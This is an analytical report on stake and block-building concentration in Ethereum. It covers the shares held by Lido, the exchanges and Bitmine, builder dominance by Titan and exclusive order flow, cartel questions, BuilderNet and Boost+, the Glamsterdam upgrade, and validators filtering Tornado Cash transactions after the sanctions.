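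Unlike a pool, Bitmine stakes its own tokens. Slashing would destroy its shareholders' money, so the penalty falls on the party that makes the decisions. Bitmine first used three outside providers to run its validators, then launched its own validator network, which was running part of its stake by June. The network also serves other institutions, according to Bitmine (2026), so the company could eventually operate more stake than it owns.

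Funds' stakes are harder to track because many funds hire a staking provider. Four Pillars names the asset manager Grayscale as one of the large new stakers but doesn't give its share. The provider Figment had a 4.5% share by August 2025, but that figure combines the stake of many clients.

In the table, Lido's stake for August 2025 comes from BeInCrypto, and the January 2026 figures for Bitmine and the network come from U.Today's *ETH Staking Skyrockets as 30% of Total Supply Now Staked* (2026). Lido's 24% in early 2026 is The Block's figure, given earlier. The November total is EconoTimes' 36.32% multiplied by a supply of 122.2 million ETH. A dash means these sources give no figure.

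| Date | Total staked (million ETH) | Lido | Coinbase | Binance | Kraken | Bitmine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | 12.6 | 32.5% | — | — | under 10% | 0 |
| Autumn 2023 | 27.5 | about 33% | 14.1% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 0 |
| March 2025 | 33.6 | 28.0% | 11.4% | — | — | 0 |
| July–August 2025 | 34.8 | 25% | 6.9–7.5% | 7.5–8.3% | — | — |
| January 2026 | 36.6 | 24% | — | — | — | 7.1% |
| May–June 2026 | 41.5 | 20.7% | 4.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% | 11.4% |
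| September 2026 | 43.8 | — | — | — | — | 11.6% |
| November 2026 | 44.4 | — | — | — | — | 11.8% |

### How many parties could stop finality?

The answer depends mainly on how to count Lido. Grandjean and colleagues call it "optimistic" to count each of Lido's operators separately and "pessimistic" to count Lido as one entity. The table below applies both methods to the shares above, at a threshold of one third. Both methods count each exchange, and Bitmine, as a single party.

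| Date | Lido as one party | Each Lido operator as a party |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | 2 | at least 4 |
| Autumn 2023 | 1 or 2 | at most 14 |
| March 2025 | 2 | — |
| May–June 2026 | 3 | at most 13 |

In spring 2022, Lido and Kraken together held more than a third of staked ETH. In June 2026, Lido and Bitmine held 32.1%, so they needed another entity, such as Binance, to exceed a third. The Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of entities that together hold more than a third, had therefore risen from 2 to 3, but Lido and Bitmine were only about one percentage point short. Bitmine's share has since grown slightly, and a modest recovery in Lido's share would return the coefficient to 2.

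If Lido's operators are counted separately, Kraken was the largest party in 2022 with less than 10%, so reaching a third would have taken at least four parties. In autumn 2023, Coinbase, Binance and Kraken together had 21.3%, and 11 of Lido's 29 operators, with about 1.15% each, would have supplied the rest. In June 2026, Bitmine and four exchanges (the fourth is Upbit, with 1.4%) had 29.2%, and eight Lido operators would have been enough to complete the third. The operator counts for 2023 and 2026 are upper limits, because they assume that Lido's stake is spread evenly among its professional operators and leave out institutional providers. If Figment still had its 4.5% in 2026, it could replace all eight operators, and six parties would be enough. If Coinbase also still had the 11.4% it disclosed in 2025, four would be enough. There is no sign in these figures that operating power has dispersed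 since 2023.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index looks more encouraging. Counting Lido as one entity, the shares in the table contribute at least 0.134 to the index in autumn 2023 and 0.068 in June 2026, including EtherFi's 4.5% and Upbit's 1.4%. The index halved because Lido shrank, and squaring the shares gives a very large holder a lot of weight. *Exploring Correlation Patterns in the Ethereum Validator Network* (2024) calculated an index of 0.1135 across staking pools and described this as low-to-moderate concentration. That may be fair by the standards of an ordinary market, but in Ethereum a pool with more than a third of the stake can stop the chain from finalizing blocks.

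The same paper found far less concentration among operators. Of the 2,496 operators in its data, only 22 had more than 1% of validators, and the largest group had between 2% and 4%. This is hard to reconcile with Grandjean and colleagues' finding that a single entity had 81,165 validators, or 14% of the total, in May 2023. The paper estimated shares from the number of validators attached to each node, so it may have counted one company's machines as separate operators.

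On the trackers' figures, the combined share of Coinbase, Binance and Kraken fell from 21.3% in autumn 2023 to 16.4% in mid-2026, so control did not simply move to exchanges. Binance doubled its share, but Coinbase lost more than Binance gained. With Coinbase's own 2025 figure, the three would have 23.4%, slightly more than before. The clearest change is that Lido, a pool with dozens of operators, lost about 12.6 points, while Bitmine, a single company with one management, gained 11.4. Lido's customers did not necessarily move to Bitmine.

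### What Lido controls

Lido's node operators have the signing keys, so only they can cast its validators' votes. Holders of its governance token, LDO, choose the professional operators and decide on changes to the pool's rules and contracts. Holders of stETH have a claim on the ether but originally had no say in these decisions. At launch, depositors also had to trust the participants in a four-day ceremony that created the keys for withdrawing their ether.

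The number of operators in Lido's pool has grown from 21 in June 2022 to about 700. Will Shannon, who heads Lido's work on operators, gave the latter figure in Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026). But 34 professional operators still run about 88% of the pool. The other 660 or so together run around 2.5% of all staked ether.

Danny Ryan, then a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, wrote in May 2022 that "Lido passing 1/3 is a centralization attack on PoS". Counting Lido as one entity makes sense if LDO holders can make the operators act together. Founders and early investors initially held a large share of the one billion LDO tokens. Buying control could also be cheap relative to the stake. All LDO was worth about $300 million in March 2026, and Lido held more than $17 billion of ether a few months later. But few tokens were for sale near the market price,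 so a large buyer would have pushed the price up. Lido has since given stETH holders a way to block its decisions.

*Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* disagrees, pointing out that Lido's stake was spread fairly evenly among 29 independent operators. A hostile majority of LDO holders could not sign votes for those operators. It could appoint obedient ones, but a validator can't change its signing key, so moving much of the stake to them would probably take weeks, and other users could see it happening. An early failure also shows some independence between operators. When an operator that ran about 2% of all validators had technical trouble, the number of missed blocks jumped, but Ethereum continued to finalize new blocks.

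The best way to count depends on the threat. Forty firms with separate keys are much harder to bribe or hack than one, so operators are the better unit for judging the risk of a sudden attack. The firms are less independent if the threat is a faulty contract, or a rule change that all of them must accept to keep their customers. Token holders are the better unit if the concern is slow capture of the pool.

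Lido's representatives have long argued that exchanges would be worse. Vasiliy Shapovalov, one of its founders, told Shen that Lido was partly meant to stop exchanges from dominating staking. Shannon now says that Coinbase, Kraken and Binance are "a lot scarier for the health of the network than a distributed protocol". He describes them as American-registered companies with public shareholders, which does not fit Binance. Sandmark puts their combined share at around 30%, nearly twice the 16.4% that Four Pillars' figures give, and even Coinbase's own count doesn't explain the whole difference. But Shannon has a good point about control, because an exchange's management can instruct all of its validators at once, whereas Lido would need to persuade or replace dozens of firms.

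Shannon also argues that a pool with more than a third of the stake would have no reason to stop finality, because its own operators and stETH holders would suffer most. This argument covers deliberate sabotage by people who would lose from it, but not a software fault, a court order, or sabotage by someone who has bet against the token.

### Do liquid staking pools make Ethereum safer?

*Your Loss is My Gain* (May 2026) examines how such a bet could be profitable. Liquid staking pools and other pools have consistently held about half of Ethereum's stake, and the paper evaluates whether they contribute to the network's security. It finds that they introduce risks that the usual cost-of-attack arguments overlook, because an attacker can profit without stopping finality or reversing transactions.

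The attack exploits how Ethereum chooses block proposers. Each proposer adds a random value to a shared mix, which later determines who gets to propose. A validator near the end of an epoch can calculate whether publishing or skipping its own block would leave a rival pool with fewer future turns. It can also try to displace the rival's blocks with its own. The researchers trained a program by trial and error to find the most damaging combinations of these moves. In simulations, an attacker with 20% of the stake reduced the blocks of another 20% pool by about 8.3%. An attacker with 10% did much worse, giving up 2.6% of its own blocks to deprive a 30% pool of 2.9%.

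To make money, the attacker borrows the victim's liquid staking token and sells it, hoping to buy it back more cheaply after the pool's returns fall. This might work, because in data from six pools over 1,000 days, better returns tended to precede a higher token price relative to ether. The correlation was strongest for Coinbase, at 0.65, and was 0.11 for Mantle. In the main simulation, the attacker puts up 100 ETH and makes a profit in 58% to 92% of trials, depending on the target. The expected gain is between 0.8 and 5.5 ETH over 60 days, compared with 0.49 from honest staking.

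These profits are tiny for the attacker in that simulation, who has a quarter of the stake. In September 2026, a quarter of the stake would have been about 11 million ETH, earning about 47,000 ETH in 60 days. A fall of just over 0.01% in those earnings would cancel even the largest expected profit. The attacker could place a bigger bet, but lenders and buyers would limit its size. The price data also show only a correlation, and traders who knew about an attack might react differently than they would to an ordinary fall in returns.

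Size did not make a pool easier to attack profitably. The simulation assumes that the attack reduces the victim's returns by the equivalent of 4%. For profits to exceed honest rewards, the reduction would have to be more than 1.4% for Coinbase's token and 33% for Lido's. The paper identifies a new weakness in liquid staking but does not show that pools make Ethereum less secure overall. Showing that would require comparing Ethereum with a network in which the pools' customers staked alone, used an exchange or did not stake at all.

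### Stake that nobody can attribute

Wan could not identify the owners of 19% of Ethereum's stake in July 2025, about 6.6 million ETH. Some may be individuals and others large organisations. This unidentified share is larger than the changes analysts are trying to measure. If one unknown holder owned all of it, that holder and Lido could have stopped finality together. If Lido owned all of it, Lido could have done so alone. Both are unlikely extremes, but Binance would have needed only a small part of it to reach one third of the stake with Lido.

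Other gaps are similar in size. For example, the labels used by Tylinski and colleagues left out 15.5%. *Your Loss is My Gain* uses a validator list in which only 4% lack a pool tag, but the list covers nearly two million validators, about twice the number active in early 2026, so it includes many that had already left. A tag may also identify a pool without showing who runs the machine.

Grandjean and colleagues found 7,855 entities with one validator each, which made up 1.4% of all validators in May 2023. Some could be people staking at home, but others could be validators of a larger owner that used a new address for each one, so counting small entities doesn't show how many independent stakers there are.

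### Solana, Cardano and Cosmos

Solana had 440.5 million of its tokens staked in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Block. That was 69% of its supply, nearly twice Ethereum's proportion. A high proportion makes a takeover by an outsider harder but does not show how many parties control the stake. Ju and colleagues found that Solana's block production, like Ethereum's, had become more dispersed over time. However, they counted keys with the same owner separately, so an operator that split its stake among more validators would have made the network look more dispersed.

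Their results for BNB and Ronin, two networks whose managers approve validators, show another limit of this measure. Dispersion rose in steps when the managers admitted more validators, and it followed the number of validator seats almost exactly, even though the same managers still decided who could have a seat.

Stake concentration changed little on Cardano, where owners assign their stake directly to pools. Tylinski and colleagues put Cardano's inverted Gini score just below 0.15 from January 2022 to July 2024, about the level Ethereum's fell to. The score for Algorand, another proof-of-stake network, stayed near zero until mid-2023 and then rose slightly. These levels are hard to compare because the score depends partly on how many small holders a list includes, and the lists cover 100 labelled stakers for Ethereum, 2,648 pools and stakers for Cardano and 18,200 addresses for Algorand.

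Grandjean and colleagues reached a milder conclusion, finding Ethereum about as decentralised under proof of stake as under proof of work. Their main analysis split Lido by operator, while Tylinski and colleagues used lists of staking pools, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Owners also delegate directly to validators on Cosmos, a family of networks, but neither Ju and colleagues nor Tylinski and colleagues included a Cosmos chain. Their results therefore cannot show whether direct delegation there led to more or less concentration than Ethereum's pools did. For Solana and Cardano, the results support a limited comparison of trends, but they do not include a count of the independent parties that together control one third of the stake.

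### Where the validators are

*Geographical Centralization Resilience in Ethereum's Block-Building Paradigms* (Yang, Öz and colleagues, 2026) maps about 16,000 Ethereum validators and finds most of them in the United States and Europe. The sample covers only about 2% of all validators, so the exact proportions may be unreliable. A government could also reach validators through the companies that run them. Bitmine, Coinbase and Kraken are American companies, and together they had 19% of the stake in mid-2026, or 26% using Coinbase's own 2025 share. American operators in Lido and other pools would add to that, so an order to all of them could affect far more stake than any one company has. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining caused a sudden drop in that network's computing power and forced miners to move abroad.

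Validators have a financial reason to stay close together. A proposer can earn more by waiting for late, valuable transactions, but its block must still reach enough voters before the deadline, so shorter distances let it wait longer. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, validators that could change region moved towards the places where waiting paid best, whether they built their own blocks or bought them from specialists. A validator that builds its own block needs to be near both its sources of information and the other voters, while one that buys a block needs a fast connection to the supplier, which then sends the block to the voters. Validators now buy more than 90% of their blocks, so the location of a few suppliers can influence where thousands of validators operate.

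## Do Ethereum's block builders form a cartel?

Titan, one of the specialist builders that sell blocks to Ethereum's validators, has made about half of all blocks since late 2025. The public record shows an oligopoly, in which a few builders lead because the most profitable traders send them transactions that their rivals never see. It doesn't show builders secretly agreeing to keep their bids low. Competing builders did make one agreement, but they made it openly, with the stated aim of reducing concentration.

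### One trade, from user to proposer

Control over the order of transactions produces maximal extractable value (MEV), as a single trade shows. Suppose an automated exchange on Ethereum holds 1,000 ETH and 1 million tokens, and sets its price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. If a user pays in 10 ETH, the exchange has 1,010 ETH and must keep 1,000,000,000/1,010 = 990,099 tokens, so the user receives the other 9,901. A trader who sees this order coming can buy just before it and sell just after it, which traders call a sandwich.

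| Step | ETH in pool | Tokens in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| Trader pays in 10 ETH | 1,010 | 990,099 | Trader gets 9,901 tokens |
| User pays in 10 ETH | 1,020 | 980,392 | User gets 9,707 tokens |
| Trader sells 9,901 tokens | 1,009.8 | 990,293 | Trader gets 10.198 ETH |

Excluding the exchange's fee, the trader gains 0.198 ETH, or about 410 dollars, and the user receives 2% fewer tokens. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025) found more than one sandwich for every two blocks. Other kinds of MEV do less harm. Arbitrageurs, for example, buy a token on one exchange and sell it for more on another, which brings the two prices together.

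The user's order first goes to the mempool, a public queue of pending transactions. Searchers, traders running automated programs, scan the queue for opportunities. To sandwich the user's order, a searcher bundles it between their own purchase and their own sale, in a fixed sequence, and sends the bundle to a builder with an offer of payment. Duschang's *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* describes a real case in which the user's order waited in the queue for ten seconds before a searcher sandwiched it.

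The builder combines bundles with other transactions into the most valuable block it can, then sends a bid to the validator whose turn it is to propose. The bid goes through a relay, which checks the block and passes on only the highest bid and that block's short header. The validator signs the header before it can see the transactions, because otherwise it could copy the searcher's trade and keep the profit. The relay then publishes the full block. Builders revise their bids throughout the 12-second slot, and in one sample a single relay received an average of 539 candidate blocks per slot.

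A block still needs a validator's key, but the builder decides what the validator signs. Ethereum has hundreds of thousands of signing keys, yet a handful of firms choose the contents of most blocks. Approvers of new rules for AI chips would be in a similar position if they all signed updates that were written by one supplier and that they could not inspect.

### Why Ethereum separated building from proposing

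Finding MEV takes capital, fast connections and good software, which large staking pools can afford more easily than someone with one validator at home. If a pool's software earned an extra 0.15 ETH from an average block and a home validator's earned 0.05, ether owners would have another reason to move their ether to the pool. In 2021, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested separating proposers from builders as a solution. In an auction, a home validator can sell its turn to the same builders and on the same terms as an exchange with 100,000 validators.

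Ethereum's rules did not include such an auction, so the research company Flashbots wrote MEV-Boost, a program that runs one outside the protocol. Validators adopted it quickly. According to Mizrach and Yoshida, builders made 34% of blocks a week after Ethereum switched to proof of stake in September 2022, and more than 90% by December. MEV-Boost gave small validators access to MEV, as intended, but the advantages of size passed to the builders.

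### From many builders to one leader

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, report that no builder had more than 20% of the market in late 2022. By September 2024, Titan and Beaverbuild together had 87.7%. In 2025, Beaverbuild moved its business to BuilderNet, a network in which several builders share transactions. BuilderNet absorbed Beaverbuild's share, and the market was still highly concentrated in December 2025.

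The June 2026 figures below come from Rated's *PBS Landscape*, and the July figures come from MEV Watch, a site that tracks builders and relays. Each set covers about one day, so small changes between them may mean little.

| Date | Largest builders' shares |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | None above 20% |
| September 2024 | Titan and Beaverbuild 87.7% combined |
| 10 June 2026 | Titan 50.6%, BuilderNet 29.9%, Quasar 15.5% |
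| 27 July 2026 | Titan 53.3%, Quasar 20.6%, BuilderNet 10.7%, Eureka 9.1% |

Mizrach and Yoshida calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.319 for builders between January 2024 and April 2025, compared with 0.101 for validators in the month after Ethereum adopted proof of stake. Their builder index appears to count all the blocks that validators built for themselves as one builder's. Excluding those blocks raises it to about 0.37. The index calculated from builders' shares was also 0.37 in June 2026 and 0.35 in July, so concentration is almost unchanged despite BuilderNet and newcomers such as Quasar. The main difference is that one builder now produces a majority of blocks, which previously took two.

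A builder that wins most blocks has much less power than a validator that holds most of the stake. The builder has no vote on which blocks become final, and it controls only the blocks it wins. If Titan alone had refused a transaction in June, the transaction would have waited about two blocks on average, or 24 seconds, for another builder to include it. If the three largest builders had all refused it, the average wait would have been about 25 blocks, or five minutes. Builders acting by agreement could therefore delay a transaction much longer than any one of them could alone. They could also agree to pay validators less.

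### Why traders favour one builder

Suppose the searcher in the sandwich offers 0.18 ETH of its profit for a place in the block, and the transactions available to every builder are worth another 0.05 ETH. If two builders have the searcher's bundle, each can make a block worth 0.23 ETH, and they will bid against each other until the validator gets nearly all of it. If only one builder has the bundle, its rivals can't profitably bid more than 0.05 ETH, so it can win with a bid of 0.051 and keep 0.179. By returning part of that to the searcher, it leaves them both better off at the validator's expense.

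Transactions sent to only one builder, or very few, are called exclusive order flow. Sending transactions this way helps a searcher keep its strategy secret. A searcher that uses a single builder wants one that wins often, so a builder that wins often receives more transactions, which help it win again.

Zhang and colleagues measured this across 5.2 million blocks from September 2023 to August 2025. They treated all transactions that called the same contract as one flow, which gave 164,249 flows. Their exclusivity score compares the way a flow divides its payments among builders with the builders' shares of blocks:

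E = Σ over weeks of [ Σ over builders of p ln(p/s) ] × √R

Here p is a builder's share of the flow's payments, s is its share of blocks that week, and R is the flow's total payment in ETH. A flow that pays every builder in proportion to its share of blocks scores zero. If a flow pays 100 ETH a week and 90% of that goes to a builder with 40% of blocks, the flow scores about 5.5 a week and passes the threshold of 108.03 after 20 weeks.

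Seventy-five flows counted as exclusive, and they supplied 70.5% of builders' trading revenue. Only seven had appeared in earlier research. Small builders had exclusive flows too. For example, one searcher sent 97.4% of its payments to a minor builder called "I can haz block?".

"Exclusive" overstates some of these flows, because the score adds up over time and rises with the amount paid, so a large flow with a moderate preference for one builder can pass the threshold. A flow that paid 250 ETH every week for two years would qualify if a builder with 40% of blocks received 58% of its payments. Zhang and colleagues had to remove one such case, the main gateway to the public exchange Uniswap, by hand. The 70.5% figure is better evidence that valuable traders favour certain builders than that they never use others.

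Pahari and Canidio (2025), in *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?*, examined losing blocks as well as winning ones to see which transactions rival builders had. Their data cover 15,097 candidate blocks that one relay received during eight minutes in December 2024. Transactions that appeared in only one builder's blocks accounted for 77.2% to 84% of the fees in winning blocks. But only 7% to 8.4% of the value of these exclusive transactions came from senders who always used the same builder.

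The two studies are compatible if many traders have a favourite builder but sometimes choose another. However, the second study has a small sample, and Beaverbuild sent only a small part of its blocks to that relay, so some transactions that looked exclusive may have been in its other blocks.

### What made the leaders strong

Zhang and colleagues divide the market's history into four eras, using a weekly Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the arrival and departure of important builders.

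| Era | Dates | Main advantage | Prominent builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | September 2022 to January 2023 | Ties to validators, fast networks | Lido, Coinbase, bloXroute |
| Algorithm Wars | January to October 2023 | Better software | builder0x69 |
| EOF Moats | October 2023 to October 2024 | Exclusive order flow | Beaverbuild, Titan |
| Oligopoly | October 2024 to August 2025 | Established position, subsidies | Beaverbuild, Titan, rsync |

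In the third era, the daily market shares of Titan and Beaverbuild rose and fell with the revenue from their exclusive flows, but this relationship weakened in the fourth era. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the leaders no longer needed steady income from exclusive flows, because searchers already preferred builders that won often. Smaller builders sometimes attracted valuable exclusive flows without gaining much market share.

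The correlations don't show what caused what. A builder whose share barely changes from day to day will probably show a weak correlation, even if losing its best customers would ruin it. Titan gained a large advantage in the value of its blocks when several of Beaverbuild's customers did not stay with BuilderNet, which suggests that exclusive flow still mattered.

*From Competition to Centralization* (Wu, Thiery and colleagues, 2024) used simulations to separate the effects of order flow and speed. Ten simulated builders competed in auctions based on data from July to September 2024. Each builder bid the full value of the public transactions plus a low, medium or high fraction of the value of its private ones. The researchers ran 1,000 auctions for each combination of strategies, then calculated which strategies would survive if builders kept switching to more profitable ones.

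When all ten builders had the same speed and the same chance of receiving private transactions, they bid aggressively and each won 10% of auctions. Delaying half of them by up to 200 milliseconds created a gap of about 12 percentage points between the two groups' win rates, but the concentration index stayed below 0.15. Unequal access to private transactions had a much larger effect. Builders with better access won most auctions while bidding a smaller share of their private value, and the others had to bid nearly all of theirs.

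Concentration under the present auction depends heavily on how searchers distribute transactions. In the simulation, the same auction produced equal shares when builders had equal access to transactions. This suggests that Zhang and colleagues go too far in calling concentration inevitable. They argue that a bid 0.001 ETH too low earns nothing and that each win attracts more order flow.

### Could builders sustain a cartel?

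In the simulation with ten equal builders, all of them would have earned more by bidding low together, because each would still have won 10% of auctions while paying validators less. But any builder could gain by bidding slightly more than the others, so the low bidding did not last. Wu and colleagues report that mild collusion emerged in an earlier simulation, and they attribute this to the narrower range of strategies that simulation allowed.

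Their own result says little about long-term collusion because it treats every auction as a single event. Real builders compete about 7,200 times a day, and relays broadcast the leading bid. Suppose n equal builders each have a block worth V. They agree to bid almost nothing and let chance choose the winner, so each earns V/n per auction on average. A builder that cheats gets V once, then earns nothing after the others return to full competition. If it values income from the next auction at a fraction δ of income today, keeping the agreement pays when

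(V/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ V, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Ten builders need a discount factor δ of at least 0.9 to sustain a cartel. Blocks are only twelve seconds apart, which is a very short time to wait for money, so δ should be almost 1.

A cartel is therefore possible in theory, but it would face outside pressure. Validators can reject low bids and build their own blocks from public transactions. New builders can enter and outbid the cartel, and searchers can send their transactions to them instead.

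### Bids, subsidies and profits

Builders pushed bids up in 2025 instead of suppressing them. *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) found that builders lost money on 70% to 82% of blocks around September, because they paid validators more than the blocks earned. Quasar began spending heavily on such subsidies to win market share, BuilderNet joined in, and Titan responded by raising its own spending. This looks like a price war, which a working cartel would have tried to prevent. Some of BuilderNet's losses may be due to a slow connection, since BuilderNet could fail to lower a bid in time when a block lost value.

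Builders were already competing intensely before then. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, a post on Flashbots' forum, found that the number of competitive bids at the largest relay had tripled since January 2023. More bids don't necessarily mean higher prices, but builders that had already agreed who would win would have little reason to spend money on submitting them.

By the summer of 2026, more than 80% of blocks were profitable. Rosenmayr and Samadi measure each builder's surplus, which is what it keeps immediately after each block. Titan made about half of blocks but took 80% to 85% of the total surplus. Its surplus rose from 30% of what it paid validators in mid-2025 to more than 80%, so it kept about 44 cents of every dollar its blocks were worth. For most other builders, surplus was about 20% of what they paid validators, so they kept about 17 cents of every dollar.

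This difference is hard to explain by a cartel. A general agreement to bid low should have raised the other members' margins too, unless Titan was secretly paying them. Exclusive order flow is a simpler explanation, because Titan has valuable transactions that the others can't include and needs only to beat their best bid. The surplus also overstates Titan's profit, since builders later refund part of it to searchers and trading services.

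Rosenmayr and Samadi work for an investment firm with a stake in Titan's parent company. Their figures come from public data that others can check, and the other trackers also show Titan building about half of blocks. But their view that customers chose Titan for its better service deserves more caution.

Titan recently stopped competing for blocks that yield no profit, and Quasar won 70% of them. Titan had little reason to pursue these blocks, so the pattern could have arisen without an agreement, even though it could look like a division of the market.

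Losing bids would provide a better test. In a cartel, the second-highest bidder would often have a block worth more than the winning bid but choose not to raise its offer. In an oligopoly based on exclusive flow, it would stop because its block was worth no more than the winning bid. Pahari and Canidio had data that could begin this test, but only for 28 auctions at one relay, and they used it to study exclusivity.

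### Deals that do exist

Builders make private arrangements with the sources that send them transactions. Among the 50 sources that paid the most in priority fees, Rosenmayr and Samadi identified 12 that probably had exclusive deals with the builder Titan, because more than 75% of their payments went to Titan's blocks. These 12 include two popular trading services, Maestro and Banana Gun, and the trading firm Wintermute. The largest payer, a sandwich trader known as jaredfromsubway, sends its transactions to all the main builders.

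These deals share profits between a builder and its suppliers, whereas a cartel is an agreement among competitors. The distinction affects the remedy, because a regulator could object to a dominant company's exclusive contracts without proving collusion.

Wintermute is a more complicated case because it used to compete with Titan. It ran the builder rsync, which built about 9% of blocks between January 2024 and April 2025. Wintermute moved its trading flow to Titan around November 2025, and rsync closed in December. A competition authority would want to know whether Titan paid Wintermute to close rsync. The public data don't show such a payment, and Wintermute may have found it cheaper to use a stronger builder than to run its own.

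Some companies also operate at more than one stage of the auction. Titan runs a relay that handled 31% of relay deliveries in MEV Watch's July data, so people suspected that it might give Titan's own builder better information about rival bids. A reply to *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race* denied that the relay favoured any builder, and said that the builder rsync had produced 40% of the relay's blocks that week. That share is some evidence against crude favouritism, but it doesn't rule out one builder receiving information a few milliseconds earlier.

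There is less reason to suspect an agreement among validators, because they sell the right to build blocks and so want builders to compete. Early builders connected to Lido and Coinbase benefited from those companies' large numbers of validators, but Zhang and colleagues found that ties to searchers were later more profitable. Validators also profit from sandwich trades without needing to collude. Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that fees from the second half of these trades fund 9.6% of builders' payments to validators.

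BuilderNet most resembles a cartel in form. Flashbots, Beaverbuild and another company, Nethermind, agreed to share transactions, and Zhang and colleagues object that members can profit without bidding against one another. But the members announced the arrangement publicly and later lost market share. They also bid differently. Flashbots often lost more than $100 on a block it subsidised, while the other two had lower costs. There is no evidence that the members fixed prices.

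### BuilderNet and Boost+

BuilderNet was supposed to end builders' competition for exclusive access to transactions by letting several builders work with the same ones. It uses trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that hide data from the machine's owner and can prove which program is running. A searcher can therefore share a strategy with several builders without their staff being able to read it. Members would then compete mainly on the quality of their block-building software.

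BuilderNet built 25.5% of blocks in January 2026 and nearly 30% on the June day that Rated recorded, but only 10.7% on the day in late July. Many of Beaverbuild's suppliers did not follow it into the network. Maestro did at first, then began to favour Titan around February 2026. jaredfromsubway gave up its exclusive arrangement and sent its bundles to everyone. Rosenmayr and Samadi blame slower connections and a requirement to run standard software, which prevented members from offering customers special services. By August, Beaverbuild seemed to have stopped running its part of the network.

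The attempt to disperse power removed Titan's strongest competitor. Sharing order flow works only if the most valuable suppliers take part, and those suppliers could still make a better deal elsewhere.

*Boost+* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove the reason for such deals. Searchers would send their transactions to a trusted execution environment, and builders would submit algorithms instead of finished blocks. The system would run every algorithm on the same transactions and choose the most valuable block. The winning builder would be paid only the difference in value between its block and the second-best one, so it could not profit from exaggerating its block's value.

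Searchers would pay the cost they impose on others. If two searchers bid 5 ETH and 3 ETH for the same opportunity, the higher bidder would win and pay 3 ETH. A searcher whose transaction didn't interfere with any other would get its whole payment back, so it could gain nothing by dealing privately with a builder.

When transactions conflict, the guarantee holds only if the system's own basic algorithm beats those the builders submit. In a test on historical data, this algorithm found the best block in 53.2% of cases when compared with Flashbots' algorithms. The design also assumes that the hardware is secure and that validators choose to use Boost+. They might not if returning fees to searchers leaves them with less than they earn from MEV-Boost. Boost+ remains a research design with a prototype algorithm.

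### Separation inside the protocol

Ethereum's developers plan to bring the sale of blocks into the protocol in an upgrade called Glamsterdam. A validator would publish a builder's signed commitment to a block, and the builder would then reveal the block's contents. The protocol would handle the payment, and a committee of validators would report whether the builder had revealed the block on time. This would reduce the need for trusted intermediaries but wouldn't necessarily eliminate relays (Frances 2026, *Ethereum News*).

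The upgrade has been delayed. In April 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026) reported that separation was harder to implement than expected. Developers scheduled a trial on the Sepolia test network for 6 October and another on the Hoodi test network for 26 October. Four days before the Hoodi trial, the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026) reported that it had been postponed. It is now due on 15 December, and developers have not set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). The official *Glamsterdam* page had projected a main-network launch in the fourth quarter of 2026, which now looks very unlikely.

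The upgrade deals with the risk that a relay cheats or fails. It will not stop a searcher from sending its transactions only to Titan, and builders' market share depends mostly on who sends them transactions. Developers have chosen a different protection, FOCIL, as the main feature of the following upgrade. It would let groups of validators list transactions that builders must include. Titan could still win half of all blocks, but it would have less freedom to leave transactions out.

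## When have validators jointly blocked or frozen transactions?

Validators on several smaller networks have agreed to freeze stolen funds, close a market or stop the whole chain, sometimes within minutes. Ethereum's validators came closest to jointly blocking transactions in late 2022, when almost four fifths of new blocks came through intermediaries that refused transactions covered by US sanctions. The validators had not agreed to do this, and the refusals delayed the transactions but did not keep them out.

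### Filtering after the Tornado Cash sanctions

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that hide who is paying whom. Users deposit a standard amount, such as 1 or 10 ETH, into a shared pool, and anyone who knows a depositor's secret key can later withdraw that amount to a different account. North Korean hackers sent it tokens from a theft of more than $600 million. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, prohibited Americans and anyone in the United States from using it (Liberty Street Economics, *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?*, 2025).

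Flashbots, which ran the largest relay, chose to comply by refusing any block that contained a sanctioned transaction, so builders had to leave such transactions out to sell through it. Blockworks put Flashbots' share of the relay market at nearly 81%. Validators that bought these blocks couldn't see the contents before signing, and many probably never made a decision about Tornado Cash.

The timing supports this explanation. From the start, relays that filtered supplied more than 80% of the blocks that validators bought, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023). But a week after Ethereum switched to proof of stake in September 2022, validators bought only 34% of their blocks, so filtered blocks would have made up roughly 27% of the total. That share rose as more validators installed MEV-Boost to earn extra income. It had passed half by 14 October, 67 days after the sanctions,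 according to Haig's *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*. It peaked at 79% in November.

Validators could avoid the filter by adding a relay that did not use one, and many did. The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023) reports that the share of filtered blocks had fallen to 27% by May 2023, when more than 60% of validators used the unfiltered relays Ultra Sound and Agnostic. Filtering had spread because one company dominated a service that nearly everyone used, not because validators colluded.

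In the Liberty Street post, Durfee and Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York examine the ten largest proposers, which proposed more than half of Ethereum's blocks. Some proposed no blocks with Tornado Cash transactions in a month, while others proposed more than 700. Proposers kept the same stance over time, but builders changed theirs as the legal situation developed. The two largest proposers, with about 40% of blocks, accepted blocks containing the transactions. From August 2023, the builder Titan made nearly all of those blocks.

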